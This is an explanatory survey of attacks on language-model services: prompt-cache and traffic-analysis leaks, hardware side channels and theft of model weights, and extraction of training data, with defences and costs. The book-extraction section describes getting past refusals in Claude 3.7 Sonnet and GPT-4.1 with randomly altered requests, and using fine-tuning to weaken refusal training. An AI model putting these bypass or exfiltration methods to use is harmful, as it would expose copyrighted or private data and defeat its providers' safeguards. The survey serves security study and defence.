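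The researchers detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache among all customers for at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. The eighth, Anthropic, shared its cache only within an organisation, as documented. OpenAI's shared cache was for an embedding model, and its chat model's cache was not shared between organisations. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

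An attacker can use the leak to confirm a guess more easily than to recover an unknown prompt. Extracting a prompt one token at a time requires detecting a single extra cached token, which Gu and colleagues couldn't do reliably. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess in the cache. The signal also disappears for short prompts. Attackers would have a better chance with a long template that contains one private detail, such as a name, because they would have fewer possibilities to try.

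Providers that keep customers' caches separate can still share a cache between customers whose requests come through an intermediary. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that used them directly. It did find sharing when the same requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that sends its customers' requests under its own credentials, so a provider treats them all as one organisation.

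On Groq, every cross-account test that reported a count of cached tokens showed cache sharing. On OpenAI, the rate was 4.8%. Both providers state the number of cached tokens in their responses, so an attacker does not need to measure response times. Fahey says that Gu and colleagues showed that token-by-token extraction is feasible, but Gu and colleagues reported that they could not do it in practice. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, then did not respond to the invitation.

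### What leaks about the model

Prompt caching revealed one fact about a model's architecture. Gu and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small reused stored work when prompts shared an opening. This is possible in a decoder because the stored results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In an encoder, every token affects the results for every other token, so changing the end of a prompt makes all the stored work useless. The model must therefore be a decoder, assuming it is a transformer like other modern language models. OpenAI had not published this, but it reveals much less about the model than the weights would.

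Traffic can also show which model is answering. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten open models. Their classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time and the category of the prompt, such as coding or summarising, 76.7% of the time. It also identified, with up to 90.7% accuracy, which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was doing.

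These are easier problems than a real eavesdropper would face. The attacker had sample recordings of every possible answer. The researchers also kept the prompt fixed when identifying models and the model fixed when identifying prompts. They ran all the models on their own server, whereas a commercial provider may serve one model on several kinds of hardware at different speeds. Correctly identifying a model gives the eavesdropper only its name, which many services publish.

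### What the defences cost

Most defences against eavesdroppers make packets larger or less frequent. In the table, the results from Wei and colleagues are the attacker's accuracy on 50 questions, and those from *Whisper Leak* are its combined score.

| Defence | Tested by | Attack before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad the text in every packet to 1,024 bytes | Wei and colleagues | Falls to 2%, the same as guessing | 230 times as many bytes of text |
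| Add up to 48 random bytes | Wei and colleagues | 100% to 27% on the most exposed system | 5 to 8.7 times as many bytes of text |
| Combine 20 decoding steps in one packet | Wei and colleagues | 65% to 9.2% on one system, 100% to 52% on another | 20 times as long between updates |
| Send five tokens at a time | *Whisper Leak* | 98.2% to 94.8% for GPT-4o mini | Text appears in larger, less frequent pieces |
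| Insert fake packets | *Whisper Leak* | 98.1% to 93.3% for GPT-4o mini | 2 to 3 times the traffic, with no added delay |

The figure of 230 times counts only the text and ignores the overhead around it. With Cloudflare's 91 bytes of overhead, an average packet would grow roughly 12-fold, from about 95 bytes to 1,115. A reply of 500 tokens would then take about 560 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Adding up to 48 random bytes would increase the traffic by only about a quarter. Bandwidth therefore seems a weak reason for a provider to leave packets unpadded, at least when users have good connections.

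Padding doesn't hide timing. Using timing alone, *Whisper Leak* scored about 83% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A provider could add random delays, or send packets at a fixed rate whether or not there is new text, but both can slow the reply. Neither study measured how much random delays would slow it.

Batching works better for some models than others. In Microsoft's simulations, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but GPT-4o mini was an unexplained exception. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent more than four tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99% against them.

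*NetEcho* (2025) reports that the defences in seven common types of deployment fail. Its attack uses a language model to refine guesses about both sides of a conversation, with an average success rate of 95%. How serious this is depends on what counts as success. The 2024 attack counted a guess as successful even though it was about the wrong illness.

Users can turn off streaming where the service allows it, which removes the token-by-token signal, but they then have to wait for the whole reply. Microsoft also suggests a virtual private network (VPN). This makes the traffic harder for someone on the same Wi-Fi to interpret, but the VPN company can still see packet sizes and timings.

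The best defence for prompt caches is to give each user a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expect this to keep much of caching's speed benefit, because strangers rarely send prompts with the same long opening, but they didn't measure the loss. Providers could also delay cached replies to match uncached ones. This would still save computing, but users would lose the faster replies.

Separate caches work behind a gateway only if the provider can tell the gateway's customers apart. Fahey proposes that gateways send an identifier for each user so that providers can divide the cache. OpenRouter's customers can already get separate caches by supplying their own key for the provider, though they lose some of the gateway's convenience and pricing benefits.

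## Can the machines that run a model leak its weights?

Researchers have recovered weights from hardware running small image-recognition models, either by measuring the magnetic field near the chip or by causing errors in memory next to the weights. None of the attacks below comes close to copying a whole large language model. Stealing a password or bribing an employee would probably work better for that. The hardware attacks differ mainly in how close the attacker has to get.

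### Sharing a machine with the model

An attacker who can run an ordinary program on the same machine as a model may learn about the model from the hardware the two programs share. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and the attacker can measure delays in their own program to work out which parts of the cache another program has just used. In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) used such delays to work out a network's architecture. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and the number and size of the multiplications depend on the dimensions of the layers. For an image-recognition network called VGG, the attack reduced the possible architectures from more than 10³⁵ to 16, but it didn't recover any weights.

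*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) recovered parts of weights using a flaw in memory chips called Rowhammer. A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in rows. If a program activates one row often enough, the disturbance can drain charge from the next row and flip some of its bits. A vulnerable cell tends to flip only if the cells directly above and below it hold the opposite value, so the attacker's data has to lie between two rows that hold copies of the victim's data. The attacker can then infer the victim's bits without reading or changing the victim's memory. If a 0 in the attacker's row turns into a 1, the victim's bit was probably a 1.

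This method recovers many bits but not all. An 8-bit version of VGG-11 has 1,056 million bits, so an attacker who recovered 90% would still be missing about 106 million. Rakin and colleagues filled such gaps by training a substitute model on up to a tenth of the labelled training data, while keeping each partly known weight near the middle of its possible range. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, their copies of some networks were more than 90% accurate. The attacker has to know the architecture already, but an attack like Cache Telepathy might reveal it.

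Graphics processors have a small scratch memory called local memory. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) reported that some chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear it between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left. On one AMD card, a single query to a model with 7 billion weights exposed 181 megabytes. Even if all of it had been weights, that would be about 1% of the model's 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

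The researchers stole a user's reply instead. Their program recognised which open model the victim was running, took the hidden state *h* entering the last layer, and multiplied it by the published matrix *W* to reproduce the output. By February 2024, Apple and Qualcomm had fixed some devices and Imagination had released a patch, while AMD was still looking into solutions. Nvidia, whose chips dominate the market, said its devices were not affected.

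All three attacks require the attacker's program to run on a server that holds the model's weights. A provider can prevent this by keeping outsiders' programs off those servers, and a frontier model that fills several accelerators leaves little room for other programs anyway.

### Why a secret weight changes power use

Someone with a probe near the chip doesn't need to run a program on it. A network layer computes weighted sums one step at a time:

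*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ,

where *w*ⱼ is a secret weight, *x*ⱼ is an input the attacker knows, and *s*ⱼ is the running total. The chip keeps this total in a register, which is a row of tiny circuits that each hold a 0 or a 1. When a new total replaces the old one, some of these circuits flip. Each flip draws a small pulse of current, and the current creates a magnetic field that a probe can pick up. The strength of the signal therefore depends on how many bits flip, which in turn depends on the secret weight.

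Suppose the register starts at zero and the secret weight is 3. The attacker measures the power for five known inputs, then works out how many bits would have flipped for each possible weight. For example, an input of 5 multiplied by a weight of 3 is 15, which is 1111 in binary, so four bits flip.

| Input | Power measured | Flips if the weight is 3 | Flips if it is 5 | Flips if it is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
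| 1 | 24 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 38 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 31 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Correlation with the measured power | | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

The correct weight has the highest correlation, but a guess of 6 would match it, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits by one place. The next step of the sum can distinguish the two, since it starts from a nonzero total.

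Once the attacker knows one weight, they can move on to the next, which keeps the number of guesses manageable. Finding two 16-bit weights takes about 131,000 guesses one at a time, but more than 4 billion if the attacker must guess both at once.

On a real chip, thousands of other circuits are also switching, so even the right guess correlates only weakly with the signal. The attacker compensates by making many recordings of the calculation, called traces. With *N* traces, a wrong guess typically has a correlation of about 1/√*N* by chance. For 20 million traces that is about 0.0002, so a right guess with a correlation of only 0.001 would stand out.

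In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues used this method on two microcontrollers, the simple chips found in many small electronic devices. They recovered the number of layers and neurons, and estimated the weights to a precision of about 0.01. They identified the activation functions, the non-linear step after each sum, by timing how long each took to compute. TPUXtract, a 2024 attack from North Carolina State University, recovered layer settings but not weights from models on Google's Edge TPU, a chip for small devices.

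Graphics processors are harder targets because they run many calculations in parallel. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. On the older board, they recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network. Collecting the traces took ten days, and some parameters needed up to 20 million traces. Recovering each weight then took about six minutes of computing. On the newer board, they recovered 316 weights from one layer.

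The researchers tested the method on a network with random weights, but it should work in much the same way on a trained model. At six minutes per weight, extracting a network with 5 million weights would take 57 years on one graphics card or three weeks on 1,000 cards. Horvath and colleagues say they lacked the resources to extract all of EfficientNet, but that a well-funded company or state would have them. At the same rate, extracting a trillion weights would take 1,000 cards about 11,000 years.

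### Language models in 2026

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked Tensor Cores, the parts of Nvidia's chips that multiply matrices for most large models. These cores apply the same weight to several inputs at once, and the researchers improved their predictions by adding up the power used by all of these calculations. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on a Jetson board, typically with 100,000 to 300,000 traces. They contrast this with the millions of traces that BarraCUDA needed, but BarraCUDA had also averaged 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same type of board, so the improvement seems smaller than they suggest.

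The same team also pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, one of Meta's smallest language models. The antenna was a metre away, behind glass. The researchers assumed they already knew seven weights in a group and tried to find the eighth from 5,106 possible values. After 2 million traces, the right value ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. This shows that information about the weights does escape, but the researchers call exploiting it "not yet practical". Tokens also hinder this attack, as they do query attacks, because they prevent an attacker from choosing convenient inputs.

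The most promising target may be a company that customises an open model. A popular method called LoRA trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the open model's own weights unchanged, so only the extra ones are secret. But there are often millions of these, so extracting them would be about as much work as extracting EfficientNet.

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, targeted a model's text instead of its weights. They ran Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and held a probe against the circuit board. A classifier used the signal given off by the last layer to identify, with 97.2% accuracy, which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", the model had just produced.

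A second version estimated the hidden state and multiplied it by the published *W*, so it could also predict tokens that were absent from its training data. For those tokens, the correct one was among the top 100 predictions, out of about 128,000 possibilities, in 67% of cases. This narrows the possibilities a lot but falls far short of revealing the reply.

The researchers made the attack easier by fixing the processor's speed, marking the start of the calculation with an electrical signal, and using prompts that always put the target word second in the reply. Still, the experiment shows that running a model at home, which hides a conversation from the provider and from anyone watching the network, may not hide it from someone who can reach the device.

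### Confidential computing and the memory bus

Confidential computing is meant to protect a model from the company that owns the server. The processor sets up a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts everything this area writes to memory. It also produces an attestation, a statement of what code is running, signed with the hardware's secret key. The model's owner can keep the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only after checking this statement. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page, chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia now offer this protection for entire virtual machines or graphics processors.

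In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed how to break it. SecurityWeek reported that they put a device called an interposer between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) gave the cost of the equipment as under $1,000. The traffic was encrypted, but SC Media noted that the encryption was deterministic. The same value in the same memory location always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can spot repeated values without decrypting them. The researchers used these patterns to extract secret keys, including attestation keys, from Intel's and AMD's systems.

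The interposer reads the server's main memory, but a large model's weights sit mostly in the accelerators' own memory during use. Stolen attestation keys are the bigger danger to the weights. An attacker with one of these keys could falsely attest that an unprotected machine is secure, causing the owner's system to send it the decryption key. The researchers showed that stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's version of confidential computing, because an attacker can run an AI workload without protection while appearing to have it. Owners can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from specific machines they know. Otherwise, an attacker could buy a server, extract its key at leisure and use it to impersonate a safe machine.

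The chipmakers don't plan to fix the problem. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope for its product, and SC Media reported that Intel won't issue a fix either. AMD's position is consistent with its technical documentation, which had already excluded such attacks. But it is unsatisfying for customers who bought the feature to avoid having to trust a cloud company, because that company's staff can open the server. A hacker with only remote access can't use TEE.fail.

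### Intruders and insiders

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 specialists about how someone might steal a frontier model. Most of the 38 methods the report lists are familiar from other kinds of espionage. They include exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, finding forgotten copies of the weights, compromising suppliers and paying bribes. The specialists disagreed widely about how feasible side-channel attacks were, but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

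RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online in 2023 after Meta had begun sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024, Mistral blamed a leak on an employee of one of its early customers. Neither leak required an attack on hardware.

RAND also defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
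|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard access controls and commercial security tools |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers; logs of sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; basic protection from eavesdropping on emissions |
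| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Fully isolated storage; added noise and delays to hide side channels |

RAND includes advanced protection from side channels only at SL5, a level it said nobody could yet achieve. This suggests that RAND regards the more sophisticated side-channel attacks as a tool for states rather than criminals. The specialists agreed less about the higher levels. Some insisted that the weights could never be secure unless access was limited to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

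AI companies generally don't say which of these levels they have reached. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. The companies have not confirmed this estimate.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that its measures for ASL-3, a level in its own safety policy, protected weights against attackers other than states. The measures include limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must authorise sensitive actions. ASL-3 is not equivalent to the similarly named SL3, which is meant to cover insiders. ASL-3 excludes some insiders, and Anthropic widened that group in 2025. Before that, ASL-3 had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

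The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic falls short of its own security standard, partly because copies of Claude's weights sit in many data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic has to rely on those companies to control physical access, although the number of sites doesn't prove that anyone working there can read the weights. The TEE.fail attack shows that confidential computing doesn't fully remove the need to trust them.

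According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a group called the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt. The companies' own security teams are trying to improve protection without slowing development.

### How long would a trillion weights take to copy?

An intruder who reaches the weights over a network still has to copy them out. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take 2 terabytes, and the copying time is this size divided by the outgoing data rate. The last column assumes the intruder first shrinks the file to a sixteenth of its size.

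| Outgoing rate (megabits per second) | Full copy | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 | 1.9 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10 | 19 days | 1.2 days |
| 1 | 185 days | 12 days |

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could compress a model by 16 to 100 times. Providers can't compress a model in use that far, but a thief can repair the damage later with further training. The researchers' main test used a model with only 1.5 billion weights, so the figure for a model with a trillion weights is uncertain, although they found signs that larger models compress better.

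A slower copy gives the provider more time to notice the theft. If the provider has a 1% chance of detecting it each day, the thief has a 0.99ᵀ chance of escaping detection for *T* days. The thief's chance is 16% for the 185-day copy and 89% for the 12-day one.

Limits on outgoing data are practical because text replies are much smaller than a model's weights. A 500-token reply is about 2 kilobytes, so 2 terabytes of weights is as much data as a billion replies, and one server could work normally under a fairly low limit. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected its limits to become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems". But the limit has to cover all the servers together. At 1 megabit per second each, 100 compromised servers could send out all 2 terabytes in under two days.

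A patient thief might hide the weights inside replies that look normal. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose recomputing replies on a separate server to check that the model would really have produced them. They estimate that a 1-terabyte model could escape in about a day through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic, and that their checks would stretch this to more than 200 days. (The paper writes "Gb", which usually means gigabits, but the calculation works only with gigabytes.)

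RAND's specialists argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would do little but hinder legitimate work. The limits don't stop an employee from walking out with a copy on a drive.

### Which routes are realistic?

For a frontier model in a guarded data centre, the realistic threats are ordinary intrusion and insiders. On present evidence, reading the weights from magnetic fields is unrealistic, because the attacker would need days beside a running accelerator and then an impractical amount of computing. Anyone with that much access probably has easier options. An attack like TEE.fail is more plausible for a state that has recruited someone inside the data centre, because it targets a few short keys rather than a trillion weights.

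Phones, cars and cameras are different because an attacker can buy one and take it apart in private. If the manufacturer has protected the model file badly, the attacker can copy it from storage. Otherwise, probing the hardware becomes worthwhile, at least for a small, valuable network such as one that recognises objects for a camera or car. A language model on a phone has too many weights to extract this way, so the phone owner's conversations are a more likely target.

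Manufacturers can add metal shielding, shuffle the order of the multiplications, or mix random numbers into them (masking) so that the power use no longer matches the attacker's predictions. Horvath and colleagues warn that shuffling and masking slow the chip down, possibly too much for a car that has to react in real time.

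## Can training data be recovered from a model in service?

Customers can get some training text out of commercial language models, including long stretches of famous books. Text that appeared only once in the training data is much harder to recover. In tests on research models, even methods that just try to detect whether a passage was in the training data have done only moderately better than guessing.

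Attacks on training data have three aims. Suppose a hospital's discharge letters ended up in a training set. In verbatim extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce one of the letters. In membership inference, the attacker already has a letter and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a patient's record, such as age and occupation, and uses the model to guess the rest, such as a diagnosis.

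Attribute inference is hard to measure because an attacker may guess correctly from general knowledge alone. *Beyond Indistinguishability* defines an attack's advantage as (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₀), where *p*₁ is the success rate with the model and *p*₀ is the success rate with only general knowledge. If 60% of the retired miners in a town have lung disease, an attacker who guesses "lung disease" for all of them is right 60% of the time. If access to the model raises that to 70%, the advantage is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Correct guesses that the attacker could have made without the model may still harm the miners, but they aren't evidence that the model leaked anything.

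### What counts as memorisation

A model has memorised a passage if training on that passage made the model unusually likely to produce it. A good model can also complete text it has never seen, so producing a passage isn't enough to prove memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training text with similar text from outside the training data.

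One test of memorisation used OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. It compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages the model was trained on with 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. Given 50 tokens of each passage, the model produced the next 10 correctly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the others, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%, which makes a long match much better evidence of memorisation. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains that the usual minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

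Memorisation increases with model size, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and prompt length. *Bits and Memories* (2026) cites earlier research that found a log-linear relationship for all three, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount of memorisation. Repetition gives training more chances to push the weights towards the same words, and a larger model has more room to store them. A longer prompt makes the model more likely to reproduce a passage already stored in its weights. A licence notice copied onto thousands of websites is therefore at much greater risk of being recovered than an email that appeared once.

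### How many attempts does a passage take?

Models choose their words partly at random, so an attacker who fails once can try again. If one attempt produces a passage with probability *p*, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker would average one success in 1,000 attempts, but could succeed more than once or not at all. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 attempts.

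*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) proposed this measure because the standard test missed some memorized passages. That test makes the model choose the most likely token at every step and checks the result once. In one example, the open model Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens right, but the correct 37th token was only its second choice, so the test recorded a failure. With ordinary random sampling, the model produced the whole 50-token passage 16.2% of the time, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

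An attacker also has to know when an attempt has succeeded. This is easy for a phone number or credit card number, which can be checked elsewhere, but harder for a sentence in a private letter. The test also makes the attacker's task easier by supplying the 50 tokens that come before the secret.

Some text is memorised but practically impossible to extract. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with a newer book by the same author. By this comparison, the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% word for word. The least likely passages that counted as memorised had a probability of about 10⁻²¹ of being produced in a single attempt. At a thousand attempts per second, producing one of them would probably take nearly seven times the age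 of the universe.

*Beyond Indistinguishability* estimates the worst case for an API that lets customers adjust how tokens are sampled. If the correct token is the model's fifth choice, an attacker could restrict the model to its top five choices and make them equally likely, giving a 1 in 5 chance of generating it. If a five-token secret consists of the model's first, first, second, first and fifth choices, the attacker's best chance of getting it in one attempt is 1 × 1 × ½ × 1 × ⅕, or 1 in 10.

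The study measures the difficulty of extraction in bits, where *b* bits means 2ᵇ expected attempts. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, 20% of book passages were extractable at 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion attempts. Further training to follow instructions and avoid copying reduced this to 0.4%, and limiting what the API exposed reduced it to 0.03%. A real attacker wouldn't know the rank of each correct token, so these figures are better for comparing defences than for predicting theft. The researchers used open models on their own machines and didn't attack any live service.

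### From GPT-2 to whole books

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training text, including people's personal information, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT, using simple, repetitive prompts that made it abandon its usual behaviour. Chatbots had seemed safer because they answer questions instead of simply continuing the text they are given. The longest exact passage recovered from ChatGPT was just over 4,000 characters.

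*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts in August and September 2025 to recover whole books from four commercial models. In the first phase, the researchers gave a model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. In the second phase, they repeatedly asked for more, without supplying any further text from the book.

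They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter book. The costs cover only the second phase.

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
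| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. These were the most successful cases, and most experiments on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. The researchers had mostly chosen books they knew an open model had memorised. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models had been trained, and none could continue it.

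The table doesn't rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more of the book when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, so a refusal doesn't mean the rest of the book is missing from the weights.

The researchers notified all four companies on September 9, 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface, although the paper doesn't say that the report was the reason. When the 90-day disclosure period ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems.

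Buying a Harry Potter book is cheaper than spending $120 to extract it from a model. The experiment matters more as proof that models sold to the public contained nearly complete copies, which bears on copyright cases and on companies' claims about what their weights store. It is weaker evidence of a threat to private documents, because popular books are quoted and copied all over the internet, while a confidential report might appear in the training data only once, and an outsider might not know its opening words.

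### What fine-tuning brings back

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an API, which can weaken its training to refuse. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. When given detailed summaries of passages from other books, the models reproduced passages of up to about 460 words word for word, even from authors whose work wasn't in the fine-tuning data.

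The paper's main claim is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, but Cooper, who also worked on the January study, disputes it. The researchers generated 100 versions of each passage and counted any run of five matching words. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" could match by chance, or the model could reassemble it from words in the summary. The researchers removed exact five-word overlaps with the summary, but this doesn't catch words the model rearranged.

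Cooper wanted the same procedure run on books published after the models were trained. The paper includes two comparisons with unrelated books, but these don't seem able to detect words leaked by a book's own summary. Another of its experiments supports Cooper's objection. After fine-tuning on machine-written stories, GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest exact match was only 18 words.

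The models had clearly memorised a lot of some books, but the paper's headline figure exaggerates how much they could reproduce in readable form, as its breakdown by length shows. In tests on authors outside the fine-tuning data, the average score was 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the matched words, or about 3% of an average book, were in runs of 50 words or more. *Coraline* was an exception, with GPT-4o reproducing 68.9% of the book in such runs.

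This method also needs a summary of every passage, so the attacker must already have the book. Cooper estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500 for 81 books, or about $140 each.

A test on Llama 3.1 405B may be more worrying for providers. The original model reproduced a lot of book text, and the version trained as a chatbot reproduced very little, but fine-tuning the chatbot on novels restored most of the copying. Chatbot training had made the model less likely to reproduce the text but had not removed it from the weights.

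Fine-tuning data can leak too, for example when a company fine-tunes a public chatbot on its support emails. Fine-tuning datasets are often small, and developers may train on them several times, which increases memorisation. *Beyond Indistinguishability* tested GPT-2 after fine-tuning on emails from the energy company Enron, and found that the easiest text to extract was either boilerplate, such as standard notices, or unusual text whose opening left few plausible ways to continue.

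The usual advice is to remove duplicates before training. The study warns that doing this too aggressively could make the remaining passages more distinctive and so easier to extract. It infers this from which emails were at risk, and removing duplicates still seems sensible because repetition is such a strong cause of memorisation. Companies can do more for privacy by deleting passwords and personal details that the model doesn't need.

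### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference relies on a model assigning slightly higher probability to text it was trained on, which the attacker measures as a lower loss. A low loss alone is weak evidence that a text was in the training data, because a simple sentence has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it.

Stronger attacks use a likelihood-ratio test. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and measures the loss of each. They then calculate

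Λ = (likelihood of the target's loss if the record was included) / (likelihood of that loss if it was not)

and guess that the record was included if Λ is above a chosen threshold. Suppose the losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, centred on 2.0 for models trained with the record and 2.4 for the others. If the target model's loss is 2.0, Λ is about 7.4. This loss is 7.4 times as likely if the record was in the training data.

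Researchers often summarise membership inference attacks by their AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Several early papers reported about 0.8 for large language models, but many compared text from before a model's training cutoff with text from after it. An attack could do well on that test by noticing new names and events. Debeshee Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that it was possible to beat the published attacks without using the model at all. When other researchers drew both sets of text from the same source, the attacks often did little better than guessing.

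Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment also divides text by date, so it could have a milder version of this problem. If newer entries are harder to predict for other reasons, the experiment would overstate memorisation.

The weak results left open whether better attacks would work. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They chose at random which records to include in training, which avoids the date problem, and used 128 reference models for each main attack.

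After one pass through a training set of typical size, the attack's AUC was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters and only 0.553 for the largest model. More passes made the attack stronger. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. This is a reason for companies to worry more about fine-tuning data than about pretraining data.

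Identifying a record as training data and extracting it from the model turned out to be largely separate risks. Of the 1,000 records that the attack most confidently identified as training data, 713 really were. Extracting even the easiest of those would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

These attacks are impractical against a frontier model. An outsider would have to train many similar models and obtain the target's loss on a chosen text, which many commercial APIs don't reveal. But the study's largest model was tiny by current standards, and larger models were more vulnerable when trained on datasets of the same size. A frontier model might therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker with enough money and access.

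### How differential privacy limits these tests

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that including any one record makes little difference to the result of training. It limits every membership test, including ones nobody has invented yet:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

The true positive rate is the share of training records that the test correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of outside records that it wrongly flags. The developer chooses ε and δ, and smaller values give more privacy. The table shows the highest true positive rate that any test could achieve at a false positive rate of 1%, ignoring δ because it is usually tiny.

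| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 20% |
| 8 | 2,981 | Practically no limit |

At ε = 1, an attacker who correctly identifies 2.7% of training records must also wrongly flag at least 1% of records that were not used in training. If a record is equally likely to be in or out of the training data, no attacker can be right more than 73% of the time. At ε = 8, the formula guarantees very little, although actual attacks may be much less accurate than it allows.

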